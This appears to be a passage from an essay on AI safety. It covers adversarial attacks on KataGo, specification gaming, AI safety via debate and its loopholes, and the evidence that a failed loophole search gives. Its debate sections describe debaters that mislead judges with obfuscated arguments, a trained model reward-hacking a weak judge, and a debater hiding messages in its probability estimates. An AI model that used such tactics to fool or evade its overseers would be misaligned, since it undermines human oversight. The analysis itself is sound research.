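Something similar happened when Baker and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to take a movable wall and run away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving, which stopped this. But the physics simulator had other flaws. Seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and hiders learned to push ramps out through the arena's walls so that the seekers couldn't use them.

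A patch can also create loopholes. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game whose rules required players to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with front-line ships as those took damage. For the 1982 tournament, the directors slowed down the swapping. Lenat wrote that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One was to scuttle a damaged ship so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

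### Attack and defense in Go

The record from Go is more informative, because researchers attacked the same program again after each patch. KataGo is an open-source Go program much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but couldn't see inside it. It learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

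The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The opponent lost its next 1,000 games, so they trained a new one against the patched program. The new opponent, which loses to human amateurs, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones that the network wrongly judged to be safe, and then captured the ring. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without lookahead. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches ahead, and still won 72% of 50 games against the original program at ten million visits.

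People could use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Many people had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. A machine's search had found a loophole that was simple enough for people to understand and use but that they had apparently missed.

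From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94.1% of games, even without lookahead. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but on one side of the board instead of in the corner.

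Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the old type was the cause. They then trained new attackers:

| Defense | Attack that beat it | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
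|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on more positions, including from both attacks above, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same | Long ring, from a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

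The defenses had some effect. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to attacks it had trained against. The long-ring attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but that attacker needed less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended program.

These results count against Armstrong's hope that a learner will infer the general rule from a series of patches. KataGo trained on many rings and still misjudged new ones, although people handle the variations equally easily. But a language model that already has a concept of a vase might generalize better from a few prohibitions than a network that must learn about rings from scratch. Tseng and colleagues also think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Their own attempt was slow mainly because finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against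 them.

This cycle also occurs outside Go. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes defenses that stop particular attacks and then fail against different ones. Developers trained models to resist attacks that alter an input in one step, and attackers responded by altering it in several steps.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, has since beaten KataGo in what seems to have been ordinary play. He lost the first game of a match in July 2026 but won the next two, as Kang (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone head start in the second game, according to Cheon (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. The match is therefore little evidence about whether the ring weakness remains. It does show how much a loophole can help, since Shin needed two extra stones and the expert using the ring attack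 could give KataGo nine.

### Why some patches hold

The patch against early passing worked better than the training on rings because it covered every case. The rules of Go determine exactly when a pass can no longer matter, so the researchers could forbid every other pass. When they trained a new attacker, they checked that it wasn't winning any games with the old trick. Nobody wrote a comparable rule for rings. Wu trained the network on examples instead, and it generalized from them only partly.

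A patch is more likely to last if it removes whatever made the bad options score well than if it removes one of those options and leaves similar ones. Even a lasting patch protects only against the weakness it fixes. After a patch stopped KataGo from passing too early, it still lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat, because it had another weakness unrelated to passing.

Developers can learn more by searching for new attacks after a patch than by repeating the old one. The May 2023 version of KataGo would have looked nearly safe in a test against the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won almost half its games against it. Developers can also record how much effort each new attack takes. Wang and colleagues found that the retrained attacker needed more compute for each gain in win rate than the original had, and they thought it plausible that much more training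 of this kind would make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute. Software engineers have tried to measure whether fixing flaws one by one eventually uses them up.

Developers who patch a safety proposal can search again for loopholes only with the people and systems they have at the time. In Arbital's story, the AI behaves well after the last penalty is added, and a new search at that point would have found nothing wrong. The KataGo researchers could train an attacker against the program they wanted to protect, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI more capable than any that exists. Designers who don't want to depend on such a search can replace the broken mechanism and try to prove something about the new one, as the researchers behind AI safety via debate did.

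## Debate: a proposal broken and repaired by its own designers

AI safety via debate is a plan for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. Two copies of the system argue about a question, and a weaker judge decides which won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. They based it on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and Christiano then helped test the claim on people, who found a way for the liar to win. Irving has since worked on two new versions with proofs.

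### The original game

Both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In one example about where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has heard very few of the possible arguments about the two places. But Alice would have used a stronger objection to Bali if she had known one, so a single exchange between strong players is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

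Debate can help a judge of modest ability settle much harder questions. Suppose Alice overstates by one how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. After about 20 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for judges who can do only a *polynomial* amount of work, meaning their effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With perfect players, such a judge can get the right answer to any problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to pick.

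The first tests went well. In one, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing them. In an informal game between people, two debaters argued over whether a photograph that the judge couldn't see showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

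### How people won dishonestly

Lying became easier when the questions got harder. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI staged in late 2019 about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One player defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They aimed for this rather than a small average benefit because in theory honest players should have a systematic advantage.

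In free-form debates they had no such advantage, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest players dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. The team changed the rules in response, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the results:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule that answered it |
|---|---|
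| Evading questions | Each side states explicit claims and objections, and the next round is about just one of them |
| Making true claims that together mislead | Players can also debate whether the claims support the answer |
| Using ambiguous words and choosing their meaning later | Players can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Returning to the same question forever | Players pay part of their score to choose the next topic |
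| Claiming 99.99% confidence where 98% is right | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The ambiguity was hard to eliminate. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest player argued that the iceberg's "displacement" increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't. The player could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. Under the new rule, the honest player can ask which meaning was intended, and the question goes to a copy of the opponent saved when the original statement was made. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't adjust its answer. AI systems are easy to copy, but human players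 had to use a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

These changes were all patches, and Barnes and colleagues planned to try harder questions and more devious players until the rules either held or failed. They acknowledged that even if the rules held against people, they might still be unsure whether the rules would hold against superhuman debaters.

### Obfuscated arguments

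One tactic still worked after all the rule changes. Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the dishonest player, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest player, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake in the argument.

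Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. It is long, a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The honest player runs a standard test that shows the number has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest player picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest player can't say which without learning where a factor lies, which is extremely hard.

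The same trick works in logic. To defend a false conclusion F, the dishonest player picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true then so is F. Exactly one of these is wrong. The player then splits each claim in the same way, using new statements, and exactly one of the four resulting claims is wrong. After *d* rounds there are 2ᵈ claims with a single error among them, so an opponent who has to guess at every split finds it with probability

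1 / 2ᵈ,

or about one in a million after 20 rounds. Bob would do just as badly in the debate about primes if he knew that Alice's total was wrong but couldn't count the primes in either half.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since the honest player might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments worried them more. Honest arguments there were also long, with around 30 steps in a tree that was less than half complete, and an error in any one of many steps could undermine the conclusion. Whichever player was lying, the judge would see one say that a long argument was sound and the other say that it had a mistake somewhere. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest player could make a long, flawed argument of this kind for every physics question they had studied, though they had not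 systematically checked whether other experts could find the mistakes.

Irving and others had raised the general problem on theoretical grounds years before. The experiments showed that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language. Although people found this loophole, it is good evidence about much stronger debaters. The tactic works because it can be easier to build a flawed argument than to find its flaw, and making both debaters more capable doesn't remove that gap. If they become good enough to factor RSA-2048, the dishonest one can use a longer number. The tactic fails only if the honest debater can search the whole argument, as the unlimited debaters of the 2018 proof could.

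### Writing out the whole argument

The first repair, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, makes the dishonest player show every step. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest player's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments stays the same regardless of T. They proved that the honest player can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

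This removes the obfuscated argument because Bob can check every step himself, with about as much work as an honest Alice needs to write the steps. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to write out a check of every candidate factor, which would take more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

The same paper fixes a problem the 2018 proposal left open. If a calculation involves chance, a dishonest Alice could choose a series of outcomes that are each plausible but very improbable together. In the new version, each debater supplies a random number and the sum decides the outcome, so neither can control it alone. Alice also has to estimate probabilities for uncertain human judgments. If, for example, she gives a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in a study and Bob objects, the judge asks many people and compares the results with her estimate.

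This version of the theorem assumes that small changes in human judgments can't add up to a large change in the answer. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than δ, the answer's probability must shift by less than K × δ, for some fairly small K. The number of human judgments is then constant, but with K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgments, far too many for practical use.

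The larger drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. For a piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer through a short computation but be unable to produce a version humans can check, because that version would be far too long. The original game avoided this problem by exploring only one branch of the argument, but this also made obfuscation possible.

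### Making the opponent estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to exploring one branch but no longer ask Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Alice scores by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

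Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim in the same way, his next estimate will be off by about one point. Alice now earns very little because she can't locate the mistake.

But Bob can also give low probabilities to a true argument with many steps, and Alice would struggle to show that he was wrong. The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest Alice will succeed only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose that each of the smaller claims has a probability of at most ε of coming out wrong. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for every ε,

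P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that most studies find it works, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 100 indispensable steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to ruin the proof if the errors never occur together. Barnes and Christiano had already suspected in 2020 that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are small, or robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws, and stability makes this idea of robustness exact.

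Let *d* be the number of times the players split a claim. The theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable, then on nearly all questions she can expect a payoff of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹,

however powerful Bob is. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. The second part doesn't need stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by offering an unstable argument. A true argument that is unstable loses too, and the designers accept this because the judge can't tell it from a false one.

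The second part also covers every strategy within Alice's computing power, including ones nobody has thought of, which no list of patched tactics can do. But the result holds only on average, so the judge can still be wrong on particular questions. Bob may also need much more computing power than Alice if she makes many claims at once, since each extra claim per round multiplies the bound on his work by about eight. And the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, because every step requires knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something as good.

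A proof can also be wrong. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors. The 2023 paper's main theorem about uncertain judgments is less likely to contain this kind of mistake, because its authors checked a slightly different version of it with the proof-checking program Lean.

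### Outside the theorems

The proofs give a guarantee about the verdict, but a debater may also care about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show how a debater in the 2023 protocol can win honestly while passing on information about something else. With K = 1, the judge tolerates an error of up to 1/600 in each estimate. A debater whose true estimate is 75% could report 75.1% or 74.9%, depending on the message. Each report reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose checking for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which limits this trick but doesn't guarantee that the debate contains no hidden messages.

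A more familiar weakness is the judge. The 2023 and 2025 theorems use human judgment as the standard of truth, and both papers leave open what happens when people make systematic mistakes. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that debate might work only above some threshold of judging ability, and they weren't sure that people were above it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides some evidence from language models for such a threshold. It compared debate with having a single AI argue its case, and found that debate helped only if the judge was capable enough.

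Training puts more pressure on the judge, because the debaters learn what persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

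This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. Unlike the obfuscated argument, this exploit did not require a clever liar. Limits of up to 150 words stopped it but also kept the critic from explaining difficult points. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them.

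The result doesn't contradict the theorems, since a judge that prefers long texts doesn't meet their assumptions. It does show that training will push models toward weaknesses wherever the real system doesn't meet a proof's assumptions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover–estimator protocol and studied how its incentives can go wrong even when the rewards carefully follow the theory. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), another group tries to do without the second debater by having a single AI prove its answer to a much weaker verifier, including when the answer depends on outside judgments.

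### Agreeing on a test in advance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a different way to settle scientific disputes, which he called *adversarial collaboration*. Researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean, so that the losing side can't easily explain the result away.

The OpenAI team did part of this. They set their 90% target in advance and wrote down what would count as success or failure. In August 2020 they also advertised for "adversarial collaborators" to test the rules. But they were trying to break their own proposal, with no rival camp to satisfy, and on the puzzle about the pipes one person played both sides. The testing still worked because the puzzles had known answers and anyone could see when a dishonest player had an argument that the honest one couldn't refute. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their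 earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic".

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, organized an adversarial collaboration between people who feared that AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity this century and people who thought it very unlikely. The two groups looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers ought to bring their views closer. The institute reported in 2024 that neither group had changed its mind much. Unlike the debate team, the groups had real opponents, but they had no puzzle whose answer they could look up. Researchers who want to know whether debate will work with superhuman players can similarly agree on a test now but can't yet run it.

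## What a failed search for loopholes shows

Designers who can't yet run a decisive test often have to rely on the weaker evidence that people have looked for loopholes in a proposal and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a loophole if one existed.

Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that a proposal has a loophole that matters. If it has one, let h be the probability that people can find it at all, and d the probability that this particular search finds it, given that people can. The probability that the search finds such a loophole if one exists is then hd, the *detection probability*.

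A search can come up empty because there is no loophole, which has probability 1 − p, or because the searchers missed one, which has probability p(1 − hd). So after a failed search,

P(loophole | none found) = p(1 − hd) / [p(1 − hd) + (1 − p)].

If p is 0.5, a failed search changes it to these values:

| | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| h = 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
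| h = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

If people can find every kind of loophole, a failed search with d = 0.8 lowers the probability of a loophole from 0.5 to 0.17. If there is only a 30% chance that a loophole, if there is one, is of a kind they can find, the same search lowers it to 0.43, and even a perfect human search leaves it at 0.41.

Repeating the search raises d but doesn't change h. Three independent searches with d = 0.8 would together find 99.2% of the loopholes that people can find. If h = 1, three failed searches bring the probability of a loophole below 1%, but if h = 0.3, the probability is still 41%. Real searches are also rarely independent. The entrants in ARC's contest all started from the same report, so a hundred of them could easily have missed the same loophole.

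A failed search is better evidence that a proposal doesn't have many loopholes than that it has none, and an optimizer that is looking for loopholes needs only one. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to have no loopholes, one or five, and that a search has a 24% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The search would miss a single loophole 76% of the time, but all five only 25% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability of five loopholes drops from 33% to 13%, while the probability of exactly one rises from 33% to 38%.

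Engineers can estimate d, for instance by planting flaws in a program and counting how many the searchers find, but they can't estimate h this way because people can plant only the flaws they can think of.

### When finding no alternative supports a theory

Philosophers of science have studied a similar inference. Direct experimental tests of string theory are far out of reach, but some physicists trust it partly because long efforts have turned up no good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) worked out when a failure to find alternatives supports a theory.

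They call a theory empirically adequate if it agrees with all observations, past and future. Let T be the claim that a theory is adequate in this sense, and F the fact that scientists have searched hard and found no alternative. Let Y be the unknown number of alternatives that fit the existing data and theoretical requirements but make different predictions. The theory itself doesn't predict F, so F can support T only indirectly. If there are few alternatives, that would explain why nobody has found one, and it would also make it more likely that the theory scientists did find is adequate. The proof assumes that:

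- anyone who already knew Y would learn nothing more about T from F;
- the difficulty of the search, which covers the searchers' skill and resources, is independent of Y;
- extra alternatives never make F more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely;
- extra alternatives never make T more likely;
- for at least two values of Y that might be correct, the higher one makes both F and T less likely.

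It follows that

P(T | F) > P(T).

This remains true if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

The argument is simpler for loopholes because careful searchers can't find one that doesn't exist. A search of a proposal without loopholes always fails, so a failed search lowers the probability of a loophole whenever the search had some chance of finding one. The proof no longer has to assume that the difficulty of finding a loophole is independent of the number of loopholes. That assumption would be doubtful here anyway, since a complicated setting probably contains more loopholes and makes each one harder to find.

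It is harder to establish how much a failed search should raise confidence in a proposal. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failure to find alternatives to a theory also supports another explanation, that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a proposal has a loophole, and thinks it equally likely that people are able to find all loopholes of the relevant kind or none of them. A search that would have a 90% chance of finding a loophole people are able to find then finds nothing. The probability that the proposal has no loophole rises only from 10% to 17%, while the probability that people can't find such loopholes rises from 50% to 84%.

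Tushar Menon objected that the argument has a significant effect only if scientists start with implausibly tuned beliefs about the number of alternatives. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. The original paper had suggested that such beliefs might come from the record of earlier theories. If earlier theories of the same kind kept making correct predictions, they probably had few serious alternatives, and a new theory of that kind may also have few.

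Plans for supervising superhuman AI have no record of empirical tests, because the systems they are meant for don't exist. The nearest precedents are discouraging. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to every training method they came up with, and the first version of debate looked promising until people tried it on hard physics questions. Dawid and colleagues see the same problem with philosophical theories, which also lack such a record.

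Another critic argues in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument* that the proof begs the question, because it can't convince an empiricist who doubts that such indirect evidence can ever support a theory. This is less of a problem for loophole searches, because they examine the proposal itself.

The no-alternatives argument can also support a general principle without supporting any particular version of it. From the 1980s, particle physicists strongly believed that experiments would confirm the Higgs mechanism, part of the theory of how particles get their mass, because they knew of no alternative. But they were not as confident in any specific model of it. Similarly, people might search the general idea of a safety proposal thoroughly and learn little about the version somebody builds. For example, the loophole that the boat found in CoastRunners depended on the layout of one lagoon.

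### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws a gloomier lesson from the history of science. Scientists often rely on *eliminative inference*, ruling out every competing explanation and accepting the one that remains. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's early doubt about this: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

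Eliminating rival explanations is reliable only if the right one is probably among those considered, and Stanford argues that it often hasn't been. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence of their time supported those theories about as well as the ones they accepted. For example, none of Newton's contemporaries could have proposed general relativity, though the evidence they had fitted it as well as it fitted Newton's mechanics.

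Someone who lists the ways a proposal could fail and blocks each one is making an eliminative inference about loopholes. If designers resemble Stanford's scientists, h may be well below 1 even when their list looks complete. KataGo's ring weakness is a small example, since human players had apparently missed it for years.

Loopholes that nobody has thought of may also matter more than theories that nobody has thought of, because a loophole people missed can still do harm if an AI finds it. Engineers can keep using an old theory wherever it works, even if nobody ever thinks of a better one.

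Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's argument a "red herring". Philosophers had already argued, in the pessimistic induction, that since so many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too. Chakravartty thought a good answer to that argument would also answer Stanford's. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, replied that unconceived alternatives also help explain why science falls short. For safety proposals, such an explanation is more useful than a count of failures. If proposals fail because the fatal option never occurred to their designers, the danger is greatest where there are many strange options to consider.

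Votsis complains that Stanford's standard for a genuine rival is too weak, since a theory can meet it even when no evidence is available. A critic of a safety proposal can make the same mistake. "There may be a loophole that nobody has thought of" applies equally to every proposal, so it is no reason to prefer one over another. To argue that h is low for a particular proposal, the critic needs to identify a feature of that proposal or its setting that would keep people from finding its loopholes.

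Other philosophers answer Stanford by trusting only the parts of a theory that they have special reason to think will last. Designers can do something similar, for example by trusting KataGo's rule against early passing but not the whole program.

### Why a loophole might be out of reach

In tic-tac-toe, h and d can both be 1, because players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a computer, or a person with enough time, can check them all. But Yudkowsky points out that this is true only if the program can do nothing except play. If it could make its transistors act as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, its options would include actions that appear on no list of board positions. The first step is not absurd, since the evolved circuit that was supposed to oscillate had also come to work as a radio. Similarly, a chess player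 at a real board can bribe the referee or switch pieces while the opponent looks away.

Settings like these are rich domains, where people may miss a loophole because they never think of the option, or because they think of it but don't see that it works.

A tenth-century person asked how to cool a house might suggest running a stream through the living room. Even if they happened to draw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would see no use in it. Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it can win with options that people wouldn't recognize as solutions even when they saw them.

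More time would not help the tenth-century inventor much, because they could go through blueprints for a lifetime and still throw away the right one. Extra effort raises d but not h, which rises only with new knowledge. So h changes over time, and a proposal that people searched for loopholes ten years ago may deserve another search by people who know more.

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives reasons to think that the limits on human reasoning are severe. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have left people with little more reasoning ability than they needed to survive as foragers in Africa. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, while a computer can easily hold far more. Every other species that has ever lived lacked the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, so a simple statistical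 rule suggests that humans lack them too.

Wolpert admits that the statistical argument is crude. It treats humans as one more species drawn from the same pool, although they are the only species known to have produced science. He also notes that language, culture and technology have greatly extended what people can do with their brains. He asks whether people could ever understand all of reality, which is much harder than finding a flaw in one training method. The essay makes it plausible that h is below 1 for the world as a whole, but a designer can't use it to determine h for a given proposal.

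### Laws that limit every searcher

People don't need to search the options one by one if a known law covers them all. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms and the electrons that hold them together, but don't change the nuclei. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn one into the other.

Alchemists failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, which was some evidence that it couldn't be done. But they had tried only a tiny share of the possible recipes, and they might have lacked the knowledge to find the right one. The law that chemical reactions can't change one element into another also covers the recipes they never imagined. It makes p, the probability that a working recipe exists, very small, rather than raising the probability that a search would find one if it existed.

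Such a law protects designers only while its conditions hold. A particle accelerator can make gold from lead by knocking protons out of the nucleus, because it isn't limited to chemistry. The proof that tic-tac-toe is a draw doesn't cover a player who bribes the opponent to lose, and the theorems about debate cover only judges and debaters that fit their assumptions. A designer who relies on a law therefore has to show that the AI can act only in ways the law covers.

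Searchers stronger than people might also provide evidence about what such searchers can do. If faster-than-light travel were possible, an older civilization might have invented it and reached Earth by now, so the absence of visitors is weak evidence that no intelligence can invent it, even one far beyond ours. Nobody has this kind of evidence for most loopholes.

### Conjectures that people failed to settle

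We now know the answers to some long searches in mathematics. Many conjectures are claims that no object of a certain kind exists, much like a designer's claim that a proposal has no loophole. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. In 2026, AI systems settled several conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades.

The *Jacobian conjecture*, which dates in its current form from 1939, is about functions built from polynomials. It says that such a function must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space around each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces. If u stands for 1 + xy, the function sends the point (x, y, z) to

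(u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so you can't tell from the output which point it started from.

Anyone who can multiply can check this collision, and it was short enough that people might have found it, so the long failure to find it looks like a case of low d. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, a forum user had remarked in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. If so, the number of years a problem has been open can greatly overstate how much people have searched. The age of a safety proposal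 could mislead in the same way if everyone assumes others have checked it.

In another case, people drew the wrong conclusion from a failed search. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody found arrangements that did essentially better than square grids, and mathematicians generally came to believe that none existed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements.

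The *polynomial Hirsch conjecture* is about polytopes, which generalize polygons and cubes to any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. The conjecture is that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected it to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not bet either way. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, which the proof-checking program Lean has verified.

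According to Huiberts, the smallest polytope in the disproof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but nobody could have found this one by testing shapes one at a time. Finding it required arguments about whole families of shapes. When people report that they tried many examples and found no failures, they may have been looking in a region that contains none.

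The disproof also shows that a counterexample can break a guarantee and still matter little in practice. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner along a polytope's edges, so a large diameter can make it slow. But Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real programs use tricks that depart from this model, such as slightly shifting the problem's limits.

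In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai organized an open online collaboration to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A second collaboration, in 2015 and 2016, tried to prove the *sunflower conjecture*, which is about patterns that must appear in large collections of sets. Neither succeeded. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI settled both problems on the same day, and that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false and the sunflower conjecture is true. The two groups were similar and had searched in similar ways, so no one could have told from their failures alone which conjecture was false.

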